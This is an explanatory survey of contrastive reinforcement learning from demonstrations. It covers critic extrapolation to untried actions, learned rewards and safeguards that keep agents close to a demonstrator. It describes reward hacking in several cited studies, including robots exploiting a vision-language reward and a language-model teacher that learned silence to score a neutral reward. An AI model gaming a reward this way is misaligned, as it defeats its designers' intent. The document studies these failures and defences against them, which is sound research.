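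The second critic learned by expectile regression with a parameter of 0.95, which penalizes an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an equally large overestimate. Its score for a given first action therefore leans toward the best recorded continuations and away from the operator's average follow-through. Part of the gain may come from this weaker demonstrator dependence, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from better representations.

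Korniak and colleagues leave the role of noise partly unexplained. When they added more noise to the operator's actions, longer action sequences became more useful on both tasks they tested. On the single-cube task, noise sharply reduced the critic's ability to recognize the true future. On the 3×3 puzzle, that ability hardly changed, yet the advantage of longer sequences still grew.

A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the critic has learned little from the demonstrator. On the single-cube task with extra noise, a critic that took 30 actions as input identified future states most accurately, but the agent trained with it almost never succeeded. Training a five-action critic to reproduce the 30-action critic's scores brought success back to about 50%, so the 30-action critic had contained useful information that the actor had failed to extract.

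### Goals beyond the end of a recording

In mazes, the recordings can limit a contrastive agent more directly. Park and colleagues provide "navigate" recordings, in which an agent travels to distant goals, and "stitch" recordings, which each cover at most four cells of the maze. An agent trained on the "stitch" recordings must combine up to eight of them to reach a test goal.

In the simplest mazes, the agent moves a point, so it has little motor skill to learn. In the medium, large and giant versions, the contrastive agent succeeded in 29%, 39% and 27% of attempts with navigate data and in none with stitch data. A method based on quasimetric distances succeeded in 82%, 86% and 68% of attempts with navigate data and in 80%, 84% and 50% with stitch data.

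If a goal is farther from the current state than any recording reaches, the goal never follows that state in the data. The critic then has no positive examples for any action in that state, and so no direct evidence for preferring one action to another. The length of the recordings limits the agent here, even though the demonstrator may have been able to continue. An engineer could easily mistake this for a limit of the demonstrator.

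Networks can partly overcome this limit by generalizing. When a simulated four-legged robot had to combine short recordings, contrastive reinforcement learning's success rate fell from 95% to 53% in the medium maze and from 83% to 11% in the large one. GCIQL's rate also fell, from 71% to 29% and from 34% to 7%, so aiming at optimal values doesn't guarantee that an agent can combine such recordings. Park and colleagues still conclude that methods with this aim are generally better at combining them than contrastive reinforcement learning.

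### Agents that do better than their demonstrators

Results on the older AntMaze benchmark show that contrastive agents can outperform their demonstrators and so do not inherit everything about them. The contrastive agent of Eysenbach and colleagues beat behavior cloning there, both with and without goal conditioning. On the "large-play" dataset, it reached the goal in 48.6% of attempts, compared with 39.6% for IQL, a Q-learning method that does more than evaluate the behavior policy.

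The comparison with IQL needs some care because the 48.6% comes from a version with five critics (two critics gave 41.6%), and IQL did not relabel reached states as goals.

Better implementations have since widened the contrastive agent's lead over cloning. On the same dataset, Park and colleagues report 39% for goal-conditioned cloning, 55% for GCIQL and 74% for the contrastive agent. A hierarchical method that aims at optimal values reaches 87%. They also say that the older mazes don't test whether an agent can combine separate recordings, so results on those mazes don't expose a known weakness of contrastive agents.

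In the 4×4 puzzle, an even stronger example, the operator pressed buttons in arbitrary order. Goal-conditioned cloning trained on the play recordings solved 0% of the tests, while the contrastive agent of Korniak and colleagues solved 58%. The demonstrator's average success therefore does not limit the agent's. One-step improvement works whenever the better action has the higher behavior value, even if both values are very low. It fails when the demonstrator's follow-through gives the better action the lower value, as with the abandoned shortcut.

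Learning from what the demonstrator went on to do can also be an advantage when outcomes depend on luck. Some of Park and colleagues' mazes contain teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. A method that judges a teleporter by its lucky outcomes will use it too readily. A contrastive critic also learns from the bad outcomes, in proportion to how often they occurred. With the four-legged robot and navigate data, the contrastive agent reached the goal in 53% of attempts in the teleporter maze, the best result of the six methods tested. The hierarchical method did better in an ordinary maze of the same size, with 91% against 83%, but succeeded in only 42% of attempts in the teleporter maze.

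### Unsafe habits

No one appears to have published a measurement of an unsafe habit passing from a demonstrator to an agent through a contrastive critic. The benchmarks are part of the reason. A test episode in OGBench ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, and the score is the share of episodes in which it does, so a robot arm that scraped the table on the way to every button would not score any lower.

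The −10/+1 gridworld does include a penalty for harm, but there the agent inherits too much caution from a clumsy demonstrator. A skilled demonstrator can leave the agent with too little. Suppose the demonstrator slips from the +1 cell once in 100 steps, while the robot slips once in five. By the earlier formula, the next step in that cell is worth +0.89 to the demonstrator and −1.2 to the robot. Training the critic on the demonstrator's recordings would lead the robot to enter the cell.

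Among experiments with a contrastive critic, Huang and colleagues' lava corridor comes closest to testing whether an agent inherits its demonstrator's limits. It shows that the critic can turn safe demonstrations into dangerous behavior, but the demonstrator had no unsafe habit to pass on.

Some habits are dangerous for the demonstrator as well, such as occasionally driving through the narrow gap B. According to the earlier calculations, a greedy robot can turn such a rare habit into its usual route, but testing this still requires an experiment that counts the crashes.

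## How an agent can score well outside the demonstrations

A demonstrator's habits affect only the scores of recorded actions. An agent may also choose unrecorded actions, for which the critic's scores were never checked during training. Suppose the operator always drove the warehouse robot at walking pace or slower. In the recordings, the robot reached the charging dock sooner when it drove faster, so faster driving scored higher. A neural-network critic may extend this trend beyond the recorded speeds and score full speed highest, even though the robot tips over on the first turn at that speed.

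### Where the score of an untried action comes from

Eysenbach and colleagues train the critic on positive and negative examples that use the same recorded actions and differ only in the later state. The actor, however, trains on the critic's scores for actions it samples from its own policy. If such an action is not among the recorded ones, no example has directly raised or lowered its score.

The lack of data on untried actions can even favor them. If a goal never followed any of the recorded actions in some state, those actions appear with that goal only in negative examples, and training keeps lowering their scores. An untried action's score falls only as far as the network generalizes from the recorded ones. If it falls less than theirs, the untried action ranks first without any evidence that it leads to the goal.

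The network does not limit how large such an error can be. With a finite number of states, the true score cannot exceed $-\log p(g)$, because $Q^{\beta}$ is a probability. For a goal with $p(g)=0.05$, the maximum is about 3. But the network estimates the score as the inner product of two learned representations, which can take any value.

Choosing the action with the highest score turns the critic's random errors into systematic overestimates. Suppose a state has 100 untried actions that are all equally good, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The actor picks the action with the highest score, and the median error of that score is +2.5, which overstates the chance of reaching the goal about twelvefold. With 1,000 untried actions, the median error is +3.2. An agent that collects its own data can correct the mistake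 by trying the action, crashing, and refitting the critic. A robot learning from fixed recordings can't make this correction because it can't try the action during training.

### Defenses during training

A common defense is to train several critics and use the lowest score. In the example with 100 untried actions, the typical overestimate falls from 2.5 with one critic to 1.4 with two and 0.3 with five, if the critics' errors are independent. But the critics learn from the same recordings, usually with the same architecture, so they tend to make similar errors. If all five extend the trend from slow to fast driving, their minimum still ranks full speed first.

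In Eysenbach and colleagues' offline maze experiments, using five critics instead of two raised the success rate on four of the six datasets and lowered it slightly on the other two. They suggest that greater network capacity caused the improvement. They didn't measure whether the extra critics reduced overestimates of untried actions.

The behavior-cloning term is a limited defense, because its weight $\lambda$ is fixed while the critic's errors can be any size. In the earlier example with one recorded and one untried action, an error of 2 was enough for the policy to take the untried action half the time. If the critic scores the untried action higher by $\Delta$, the best policy takes it with probability

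$$1-\frac{\lambda}{(1-\lambda)\,\Delta}$$

or never, if this expression is negative. At $\lambda=0.5$, the policy ignores any gap of 1 or less, but at a gap of 10 it takes the untried action 90% of the time.

The cloning term can also overfit. Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) found in *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* that, with a large image encoder, the cloning loss stayed low on the training data but began to rise on held-out data after 50,000 updates. The actor was getting worse at predicting the recorded actions in images it had not trained on.

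They responded with several changes to the training setup. Randomly cropping the images reduced overfitting. With a small encoder, the agent succeeded in 81% of attempts at a simulated drawer task, compared with 28% with the large one. Starting the last layer's weights extremely close to zero raised success from 33% to 82%. They also normalized the activations in each layer and used batches of 2,048 examples. On a real robot arm, the resulting method succeeded in 60% of attempts at two tasks on which the comparison methods made no progress, though each task was attempted only ten times.

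These changes improve the critic and the actor without adding examples of untried actions. Matching each action in a batch of 2,048 with the later states of all the others yields almost 4.2 million negative examples, but they all use the same 2,048 recorded actions. The experiments also used a temporal-difference version of contrastive learning, in which the training target for a recorded action includes the critic's score for the learned policy's next action. An inflated score for an untried action can therefore spread to the recorded actions that lead to it. A plain contrastive critic learns only from recorded futures, so it doesn't feed such errors back into its own training.

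Zheng and colleagues did look at one way an agent can exploit a poor critic. In a task that required pushing a block and opening a drawer, earlier methods often moved the arm to its position in the goal image but left the block where it was. A Q-learning critic gave an image of this failure a high value, while the contrastive critic gave it a low one, possibly because contrastive training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. The correction for a negative example is proportional to $\sigma(f)$, which is 0.98 at a score of 4 and 0.02 at a score of −4. The evidence is one image and one trajectory, and the correction still applies only to recorded actions.

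### When the critic becomes a reward

The problem gets worse when an engineer freezes the critic and uses its output as a reward for a second learner. This learner can visit unfamiliar states and collect reward there at every step. Even if the critic is accurate, the learner can linger near the goal, like the robot that stood just short of the shelf.

Suppose a potential $\Phi(s)$, derived from the critic, is 0.5 at the start, 0.9 just outside the dock and 1 in the dock. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the episode ends when the robot docks. An engineer could pay the robot the potential of each state it enters, or the discounted change in potential:

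$$r_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

| Behavior | Total if paid the potential | Total if paid the discounted change |
|---|---|---|
| Drives up to the dock and enters | 1.80 | 0.31 |
| Drives up, returns to the start, drives up again and enters | 2.81 | 0.16 |
| Drives up and waits outside forever | 9.00 | −0.50 |

With the potential itself as the reward, waiting outside pays five times as much as docking. With the discounted change, each step of waiting costs $0.9-0.9\times0.9=0.09$. More generally, the intermediate potentials cancel when we add up the discounted rewards:

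$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The total reward depends only on where the robot starts, where it ends and how long it takes, so detours and loops earn nothing, provided the potential at the goal is positive. A contrastive critic's score is a logarithm and can be negative, and using a negative score as the potential would reward delay. Exponentiating the score avoids this by making it positive.

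The discounted change does not protect against states that the critic overrates. Suppose the critic wrongly assigns a potential of 5 to an unfamiliar spot behind a shelf, and the episode stops after ten steps. An agent that ends there scores $0.9^{10}\times5-0.5=1.24$, four times as much as it would by docking.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a related reward in *TimeRewarder*. They trained a model on expert videos to predict how far apart in time two frames are, then froze it. They rewarded a second learner for the progress the model predicted between consecutive frames and for completing the task. The training pairs included frames in reverse order, so the learner can earn a negative reward for losing progress. It succeeded almost every time on nine of ten simulated manipulation tasks.

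Their model is not a contrastive critic, and the reward in their experiments omits the discount factor from the change in progress. A learner that discounts future rewards can therefore gain a little reward from loops. In the dock example, driving up and back once would earn $0.4-0.9\times0.4=0.04$. The model can also confuse moments that look the same. If an arm passes through the same position four steps and one step before the end, a model that receives single frames predicts the average, 2.5 steps.

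### Robots that exploited learned rewards

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to judge whether a simulated robot arm had completed a nut-assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm did not complete the task in any of five runs. The model often reported success too early, for instance while the arm was still picking up the nut.

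Gumbsch and colleagues reduced these false rewards by automatically rewriting the reward model's instructions. They tested each new version on a few demonstrations, weighting the rate of correct rejections 100 times as heavily as the rate of correctly recognized successes. The rewritten instructions improved the policies trained on the reward. This reward model judged task success rather than estimating a demonstrator's chance of reaching a goal, so the case shows how agents exploit learned rewards in general.

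*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with a reward model closer to a contrastive critic. It uses contrastive learning on general videos to train a network to compare short clips. For each robot task, it takes one successful demonstration and computes the reward as follows.

1. Compare the robot's latest five frames with every clip from the demonstration and find the best match.
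2. Accept the match only if its similarity exceeds a threshold, which comes from comparing the demonstration with itself.
3. Pay a reward of 1 if the accepted match lies further along the demonstration than any earlier accepted match.

The robot cannot earn repeated rewards by holding a pose that resembles success, because the program rewards each level of progress only once. A version that used the raw similarity as the reward at every step performed worse across nine simulated tasks.

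Yang and colleagues compared the rewards for one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth, with and without the confidence threshold. The failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one with the threshold, and about 1.9 times as much without it. Under four other reward models, it earned between 0.82 and 0.97 times as much. A threshold like this protects only if unfamiliar clips receive low similarity scores, so a failure that closely resembles the demonstration could still earn a reward.

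### Limiting where the agent goes

A reward can be reasonable for ordinary behavior and fail only when an agent optimizes it, which makes reward hacking hard to define. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If an agent may use any policy, including ones that randomize, almost every pair of rewards is hackable. The exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which at least one reward values all policies equally.

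*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy is a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. When a contrastive critic serves as the proxy, the natural base policy is the demonstrator.

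Their traffic example shows how the correlation can break down. A few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers, and the true aim is to reduce everyone's total commuting time. Average speed is a good proxy under normal driving because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. But cars optimized for average speed block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

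One can limit this danger by keeping the agent close to the base policy's occupancy measure $\mu$, the discounted distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. Let $J(\pi,R)$ be the average true reward of policy $\pi$, $\tilde R$ the proxy, $\rho$ the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy $\pi_0$, and $\sigma$ each reward's standard deviation there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

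$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\ge\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^{2})\,\chi^{2}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If the $\chi^2$ divergence is 1, the true reward must rise by at least $(1-0.6)/0.8=0.5$ standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. The theorem gives no guarantee if the new policy leaves the states and actions that the base policy visits.

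#### Why similar actions can lead to different states

Limiting the agent's choice of actions in each state is a weaker safeguard because small differences add up. Suppose a demonstrator steps left or right with equal probability, and an agent steps left 60% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.02 at each step, but after 100 steps the agent is on average 20 steps to the left. The demonstrator would end up at least that far left less than 3% of the time.

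Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions, and insulin dosing, and in a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), with the traffic and insulin figures in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | Action-level KL penalty | Occupancy $\chi^2$ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
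| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The occupancy penalty did better than the action-level KL penalty on all four tasks, most clearly on insulin dosing, where slightly smaller doses kept the policy close to the base policy at each step but led to very different blood sugar levels. In traffic, the action-level penalty prevented most of the damage, and penalizing differences in the visited states alone worked no better. These figures are favorable for every method because the experimenters used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength.

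They estimated the occupancy divergence by training a classifier to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the base policy's. Its training data include the agent's own actions, which a contrastive critic's negative examples lack. But collecting these actions requires running the agent in the environment or a simulator, so this method would not work with fixed recordings alone.

### Staying close to an imitation of the demonstrator

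An engineer who wants to keep an agent close to human demonstrators often has only a model that imitates them. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that keeping an agent close to such a model does not necessarily prevent it from behaving badly.

Suppose an operator never drives the robot into a restricted loading bay. The imitation model cannot exclude that action, so it gives it a probability of 1%. A robot that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from it, and the operator's divergence from the model is only about 0.01. But the robot enters the bay 1% of the time, so its divergence from the operator is infinite.

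Their main theorem is about an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behavior and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

1. For any program that describes the demonstrator, there is a variant that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then pursues the agent's reward.
2. Until that event, the recordings fit both programs equally well, so more data cannot lower the variant's weight relative to the original.
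3. If the variant is $\Delta$ bits longer, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight.
4. An agent can therefore follow the variant after the event at a total KL cost of about $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues.

This is dangerous only under certain conditions. The event must be new and simple to describe, such as the first power cut in a warehouse. The reward must also be simple, and the agent must be capable enough to find a policy that nearly maximizes it. The limit on divergence must be loose enough to cover the $\Delta$ bits. Finally, nearly maximizing the reward must be harmful, which is plausible for a flawed reward but isn't true for every task.

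Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They first tried a fixed penalty for departing from Mixtral's own predictions, but once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. They then set a strict limit on KL divergence from those predictions for each conversation. With a limit of 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms), the agent learned to say nothing. The student also fell silent, and the reward model gave its empty replies a neutral score, half the maximum. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently.

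With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always follow a pattern to which the imitator gives a probability of only $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. The agent uses most of the budget at the start, because after it has been silent for a while, Mixtral also predicts more silence. Another language model judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 89%. The experiment did not confirm that reward-maximizing behavior is generally simple, and the result was poor teaching rather than a catastrophe.

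A $\chi^2$ limit is stricter about rare behavior, and this pattern would have a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 22,000 over a whole conversation. But any limit relative to an imitator will reflect the imitator's mistakes about what the demonstrator might do.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns it, and that asks for help when the models disagree. If the true demonstrator is among those models, an agent that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the demonstrator. No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and a low limit on how far the agent may depart from it could force the agent to ask for help often.

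Neither Laidlaw and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues tested a contrastive critic. The safeguards they studied restrict the agent's behavior. A critic's dependence on the demonstrator affects only the scores of recorded actions, so it does not by itself prevent exploitation.

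## Critics that depend less on the demonstrator, and what they give up

A critic that scores three actions at once leaves out two steps of the operator's follow-through. Other contrastive methods go further and score an action by what a different policy, ideally the best one, would do next. At the warehouse fork, such a critic would correct the low score of A1, the harmless gap that the operator usually abandoned. It would also raise the score of A2, the narrow gap where one in ten attempts to drive through ends in a crash.

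### Replacing the demonstrator's next action

The discounted occupancy obeys a recursion over a single step:

$$p^{\pi}(g\mid s,a)=(1-\gamma)\Pr(s'=g\mid s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\big[p^{\pi}(g\mid s',a')\big]$$

The first term covers arriving at the goal on the next step, and the second covers arriving later. The policy enters only through the next action $a'$. In a plain contrastive critic, the behavior policy chose that action and everything after it. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, instead draw $a'$ from the policy that the agent is currently learning. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, they train a classifier on three examples:

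1. The next state $s'$, labeled "future", with weight $1-\gamma$.
2. A random state $g$ from the data, labeled "random", with weight 1.
3. The same random state $g$, labeled "future", with weight $\gamma w$. Here $w=e^{f(s',a',g)}$, and $a'$ is what the current policy would do in $s'$ if it were pursuing $g$.

The weight $w$ is the critic's own estimate of how much likelier $g$ is after $(s',a')$ than at random. For a given $(s,a)$ and $g$, the "future" examples have a total weight of $(1-\gamma)\Pr(s'=g\mid s,a)+\gamma\,p(g)\,\mathbb{E}[w]$, and the "random" examples have a weight of $p(g)$. The exponentiated score of the best classifier is the ratio of the two:

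$$e^{f(s,a,g)}=\frac{(1-\gamma)\Pr(s'=g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{f(s',a',g)}\big]$$

This is the recursion above, divided by $p(g)$. The recordings now supply only single steps, and the result describes the learned policy as it pursues $g$. It also no longer averages over people who wanted different things. With finitely many states and actions, C-learning converges to the optimal policy.

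Suppose the warehouse robot starts by copying the operator. The first critic assigns A1 a value of 0.162, but it also assigns 1 to driving on from the halfway point and 0 to leaving. The improved policy drives on, so the next critic values A1 at $0.9\times1=0.9$, above the detour's 0.729. Success conditioning also corrected A1, but only after the robot had collected new trips. Here the old recordings are enough because the operator drove on from the halfway point in some of them. If none of them included that step, the critic would have to extrapolate, with the risks that unrecorded actions bring.

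Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023), in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, apply the same recursion to the multiple-choice loss and call the result TD InfoNCE. They prove that its estimates converge to the learned policy's occupancy when there are finitely many states and the loss uses exact averages instead of batch averages.

In one test of TD InfoNCE, the agent learned from recordings of Z-shaped paths in a small gridworld and then had to travel between points that no single recording connected. TD InfoNCE joined pieces of different recordings into a C-shaped route, while plain contrastive reinforcement learning failed. In a second test, 95% of the recordings followed a long path to the goal and 5% followed a short one. TD InfoNCE took the short path, while the plain method took the long one.

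The second result more likely reflects the plain critic's poor estimate of the rare path than demonstrator dependence. An ideal contrastive critic would also score the short path higher, because the frequency of an action cancels out of the score and the recordings that started on the short path also finished on it. Zheng and colleagues, too, interpret the result as a difference in data efficiency.

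Another of their experiments measures that difference directly. Both kinds of critic estimated the occupancy of the random policy that produced the data, so neither was describing a policy other than the demonstrator's. TD InfoNCE needed about 6,500 recorded steps to match the accuracy that the plain critic reached with ten million. Temporal-difference training therefore reduces the data a critic needs as well as letting it describe a different policy, and we can't tell from a higher success rate how much of the gain comes from the second change.

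On the offline AntMaze datasets, TD InfoNCE succeeded in 87% of attempts on "medium-play", against 73% for the plain contrastive agent. On "large-play" it did no better, at 47% against 49%. Zheng and colleagues kept a cloning term in these experiments, so the demonstrator still influenced the agent's actions directly. They also took the plain agent's results from its original paper.

### What the triangle inequality can and can't repair

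Temporal-difference critics learn partly from their own estimates, so errors can build up. If each update adds an error of at most $\delta$, the total can reach $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 times $\delta$ at a discount of 0.99. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, look for a way to combine recordings without this feedback. They define a "successor distance" between states:

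$$d(s,g)=\min_{\pi}\;\log\frac{p^{\pi}(g\mid g)}{p^{\pi}(g\mid s)}$$

The numerator makes the distance from a state to itself zero, which a raw contrastive score does not. They prove that this distance is a quasimetric even when actions have random results. It may differ by direction, but it obeys the triangle inequality

$$d(s,g)\le d(s,w)+d(w,g)$$

for every waypoint $w$. A contrastive critic supplies an estimate as the difference $f(g,a,g)-f(s,a,g)$, in which $p(g)$ cancels. A network whose architecture enforces the inequality then learns the distances. If one recording runs from $s$ to $w$ and another from $w$ to $g$, the network must assign a finite distance to the whole trip, though nobody made it.

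In a two-dimensional navigation task with four types of recorded path, their agent reached about 80% of randomly chosen goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. One of the earlier methods, plain contrastive reinforcement learning, used the same contrastive features, so the inequality probably accounts for much of the gain. On "large-play", one version of the method succeeded in 68% of attempts, although the comparison covered only small networks.

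The definition takes a minimum over policies, but training draws future states from the recordings, so the contrastive estimates still describe the demonstrator. We can see the consequence at A1 by converting distances into steps. According to a lemma in the same paper, $e^{-d}$ is the average of $\gamma^{T}$, where $T$ is the arrival time. Dividing $d$ by $-\ln\gamma$ gives a distance of 4 when arrival in four steps is certain, and any chance of never arriving increases it.

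By this measure the detour is 4 steps long and A1 is 18.3, because the operator so often leaves it. Using the halfway point as a waypoint doesn't help, since it is 1 step from the fork and 17.3 from the dock, which again adds up to 18.3. The operator's distances between these states already satisfy the triangle inequality, so A1 keeps its bad score.

The trained network might do better than this. Its distances between state-action pairs do not depend on the action at the destination, which could let it continue from a waypoint with the best recorded action. This tendency would conflict with the contrastive estimates, and the paper does not examine which effect is stronger in a case like A1.

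### From the demonstrator's distances to the shortest ones

Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD), which Myers and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds two constraints that would correct A1. Action invariance requires

$$d\big(s,(s,a)\big)=0,$$

meaning that choosing an action takes no time. Combined with the triangle inequality, it gives $d(s,g)\le\min_a d((s,a),g)$. A state can then be no farther from the goal than its best action is. At the halfway point of A1, driving on is one step from the dock, so the state's own distance falls from 17.3 to 1.

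The other constraint requires consistency with the dynamics, the probabilities with which an action leads to each next state:

$$d\big((s,a),g\big)=-\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{-d(s',g)}\big]-\log\gamma$$

The dynamics constraint passes the correction back to the fork, where A1 becomes 2 steps long. It also handles random outcomes that waypoints can't. Suppose a lift leaves the robot on either side of an aisle with equal probability, and the dock is one step from both sides. A route that uses one side as its waypoint counts only half of the trips, so the triangle inequality can't recover the full value. The dynamics constraint can, because it averages over both sides.

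Under the theorem, repeatedly enforcing all the constraints on the demonstrator's contrastive distance makes it converge to the optimal distance if the data policy covers all states and actions. Human demonstrations rarely provide such coverage, because people don't try every action in every situation.

The practical method also stops short of the optimal distance. It minimizes the contrastive loss plus $\zeta$ times the losses for the two constraints. A larger $\zeta$ moves the critic further from the demonstrator's distances. In theory the contrastive loss should fade out during training, but Myers and colleagues kept $\zeta$ fixed at 0.01 or 0.1, depending on how much stitching and randomness they expected in each task. They also kept a cloning term when training the policy.

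The table gives success rates in percent from OGBench, where "navigate" recordings are long trips and "stitch" recordings are short pieces. The middle column gives the rates for successor distances without the two extra constraints.

| Task and data | Plain contrastive | Successor distances | TMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, medium maze, stitch | 36.2 | 64.8 | 68.5 |
| Humanoid, large maze, stitch | 4.0 | 9.3 | 23.0 |
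| Four-legged robot, large maze, stitch | 10.8 | 29.0 | 37.3 |
| Point, teleporter maze, stitch | 4.1 | 15.7 | 29.3 |
| Four-legged robot, teleporter maze, exploratory data | 19.5 | 0.2 | 49.6 |
| Scene with drawer and window, noisy | 1.2 | 4.0 | 19.6 |
| Three cubes from images, noisy | 15.6 | 16.1 | 17.7 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, navigate | 82.7 | 84.1 | 81.5 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze from images, navigate | 47.2 | 37.3 | 40.1 |

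TMD gains most where the agent has to stitch short recordings together, though its constraints seem to help elsewhere too. With long recordings, the plain critic does about as well as TMD or better for the four-legged robot, but TMD is ahead for the humanoid, with 64.6% against 59.9% in the medium maze and 9.2% against 0.7% in the giant one.

The noisy scene task is weaker evidence for TMD than the table suggests. Myers and colleagues took the plain contrastive result from the benchmark, but Korniak and colleagues' critics reached 17% with one action and 30% with three on the same data. Better policy extraction or longer action sequences can therefore match or exceed TMD's gain.

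The teleporter results are also mixed. TMD beat the plain critic by a wide margin in the point maze, but another method that aims at optimal values reached 44.4%, and simple goal-conditioned cloning reached 31.5%. The comparison omits the teleporter dataset with long recordings, where plain contrastive reinforcement learning did best of the benchmark's original methods.

### Why the demonstrator's part remains useful

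Myers and colleagues removed one part of TMD at a time in the point teleporter maze. Success fell from 29.3% to 18.5% without the dynamics constraint, to 13.3% without action invariance, and to 9.8% without the contrastive loss, the part that ties the critic to the demonstrator. Similarly, Eysenbach and colleagues found that a hybrid of C-learning and plain contrastive training worked better than C-learning alone on two robot-arm tasks, pushing an object and opening a drawer.

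A demonstrator's future can be useful to estimate even when it is the wrong quantity, because the recordings show it directly. This may be why methods trained on recorded futures often outperform Q-learning, though Myers and colleagues leave open which kind of error is larger.

In their own table, the plain contrastive agent succeeded in 59.9% of attempts in the medium humanoid maze with long recordings, compared with 27.3% for GCIQL, the goal-conditioned form of Q-learning. GCIQL did better in the point teleporter maze with short recordings, at 25.2% to the plain agent's 4.1%. Which agent does better probably depends on the task, the length of the recordings and how well the demonstrator followed through.

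### One correction for two different gaps

Suppose an engineer overcomes these difficulties and obtains a perfect critic for the optimal policy. The last column gives the optimal value when a crash also carries a penalty of 2, on a scale where arriving on the first step is worth 1.

| Route | Operator's value | Optimal value | Optimal value with a crash cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
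| A1, harmless gap | 0.162 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| A2, narrow gap | 0.162 | 0.810 | 0.630 |

When the robot chooses between the detour and A1, the optimal critic corrects a mistake, and the robot stops taking the detour. The same critic also makes the robot choose A2 over the detour, which sends it into a gap where it crashes 10% of the time. The operator's tendency to turn back had lowered the scores of A1 and A2 to the same low level. A method that removes the effect of this tendency, without any other information about harm, removes the protection along with the mistake.

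Successor distances do not avoid this, even though a wrecked robot is infinitely far from the dock. The critic averages $e^{-d}$, and an infinite distance contributes zero to that average, so a 10% chance of a crash only multiplies the result by 0.9. At a discount of 0.9, that is the same as arriving one step later, so A2 counts as 3 steps and still beats the detour's 4.

At a discount of 0.995, which Myers and colleagues used for TMD, the same risk counts as 21 extra steps. The robot would then take the detour, but it would still accept a 10% risk of crashing to save 22 steps. For a given discount, a given risk of failure counts as the same number of steps whether failure means a harmless stop or a wreck.

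### Giving harm its own cost

The simplest correction is to subtract a penalty $c$ for each crash. As with shortcut B, this lowers the optimal value of A2 to $0.81-0.09c$, which is below the detour's 0.729 once $c$ exceeds 0.9. A1 has no crashes and keeps its value of 0.9, so the penalty distinguishes the two gaps, which the operator's habits could not do.

An engineer who can't decide how heavily to penalize a crash could limit the average crash rate instead. Suppose the limit is one crash per 1,000 visits to the fork, and the robot can choose only A2 or the detour. Since one in ten trips through A2 ends in a crash, the robot may enter A2 on up to 1% of visits. The limit still permits the dangerous route occasionally, so an engineer who wants to rule out A2 entirely has to forbid it.

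Either approach needs an estimate of how often the robot will crash, and that estimate must be for the same policy as the value of reaching the dock. A plain contrastive critic with the wreck as its goal would give A2 a discounted crash probability of 0.018, because the operator drove on only 20% of the time. The robot always drives on, so the correct figure is 0.09. Combining the operator's crash estimate with an optimal critic for the dock would therefore understate the risk fivefold, and the robot would take the detour only if the crash penalty exceeded 4.5, instead of 0.9.

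TD InfoNCE may provide a way to get the right estimate. Its critic takes the policy's goal and the future state as separate inputs, so it could estimate how likely a wreck is while the robot pursues the dock. C-learning's standard critic can't do this because it uses the same input for both. Zheng and colleagues also give a formula for turning TD InfoNCE's estimates into the value of an arbitrary reward, which could include a penalty for crashes.

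This remains a proposal. Experiments with C-learning, TD InfoNCE, successor distances and TMD measured how well agents reached goals or predicted future states, without a separate cost for harm. The recordings would also have to include crashes at their true rate, because the cost has no effect if trips that ended in crashes are missing.

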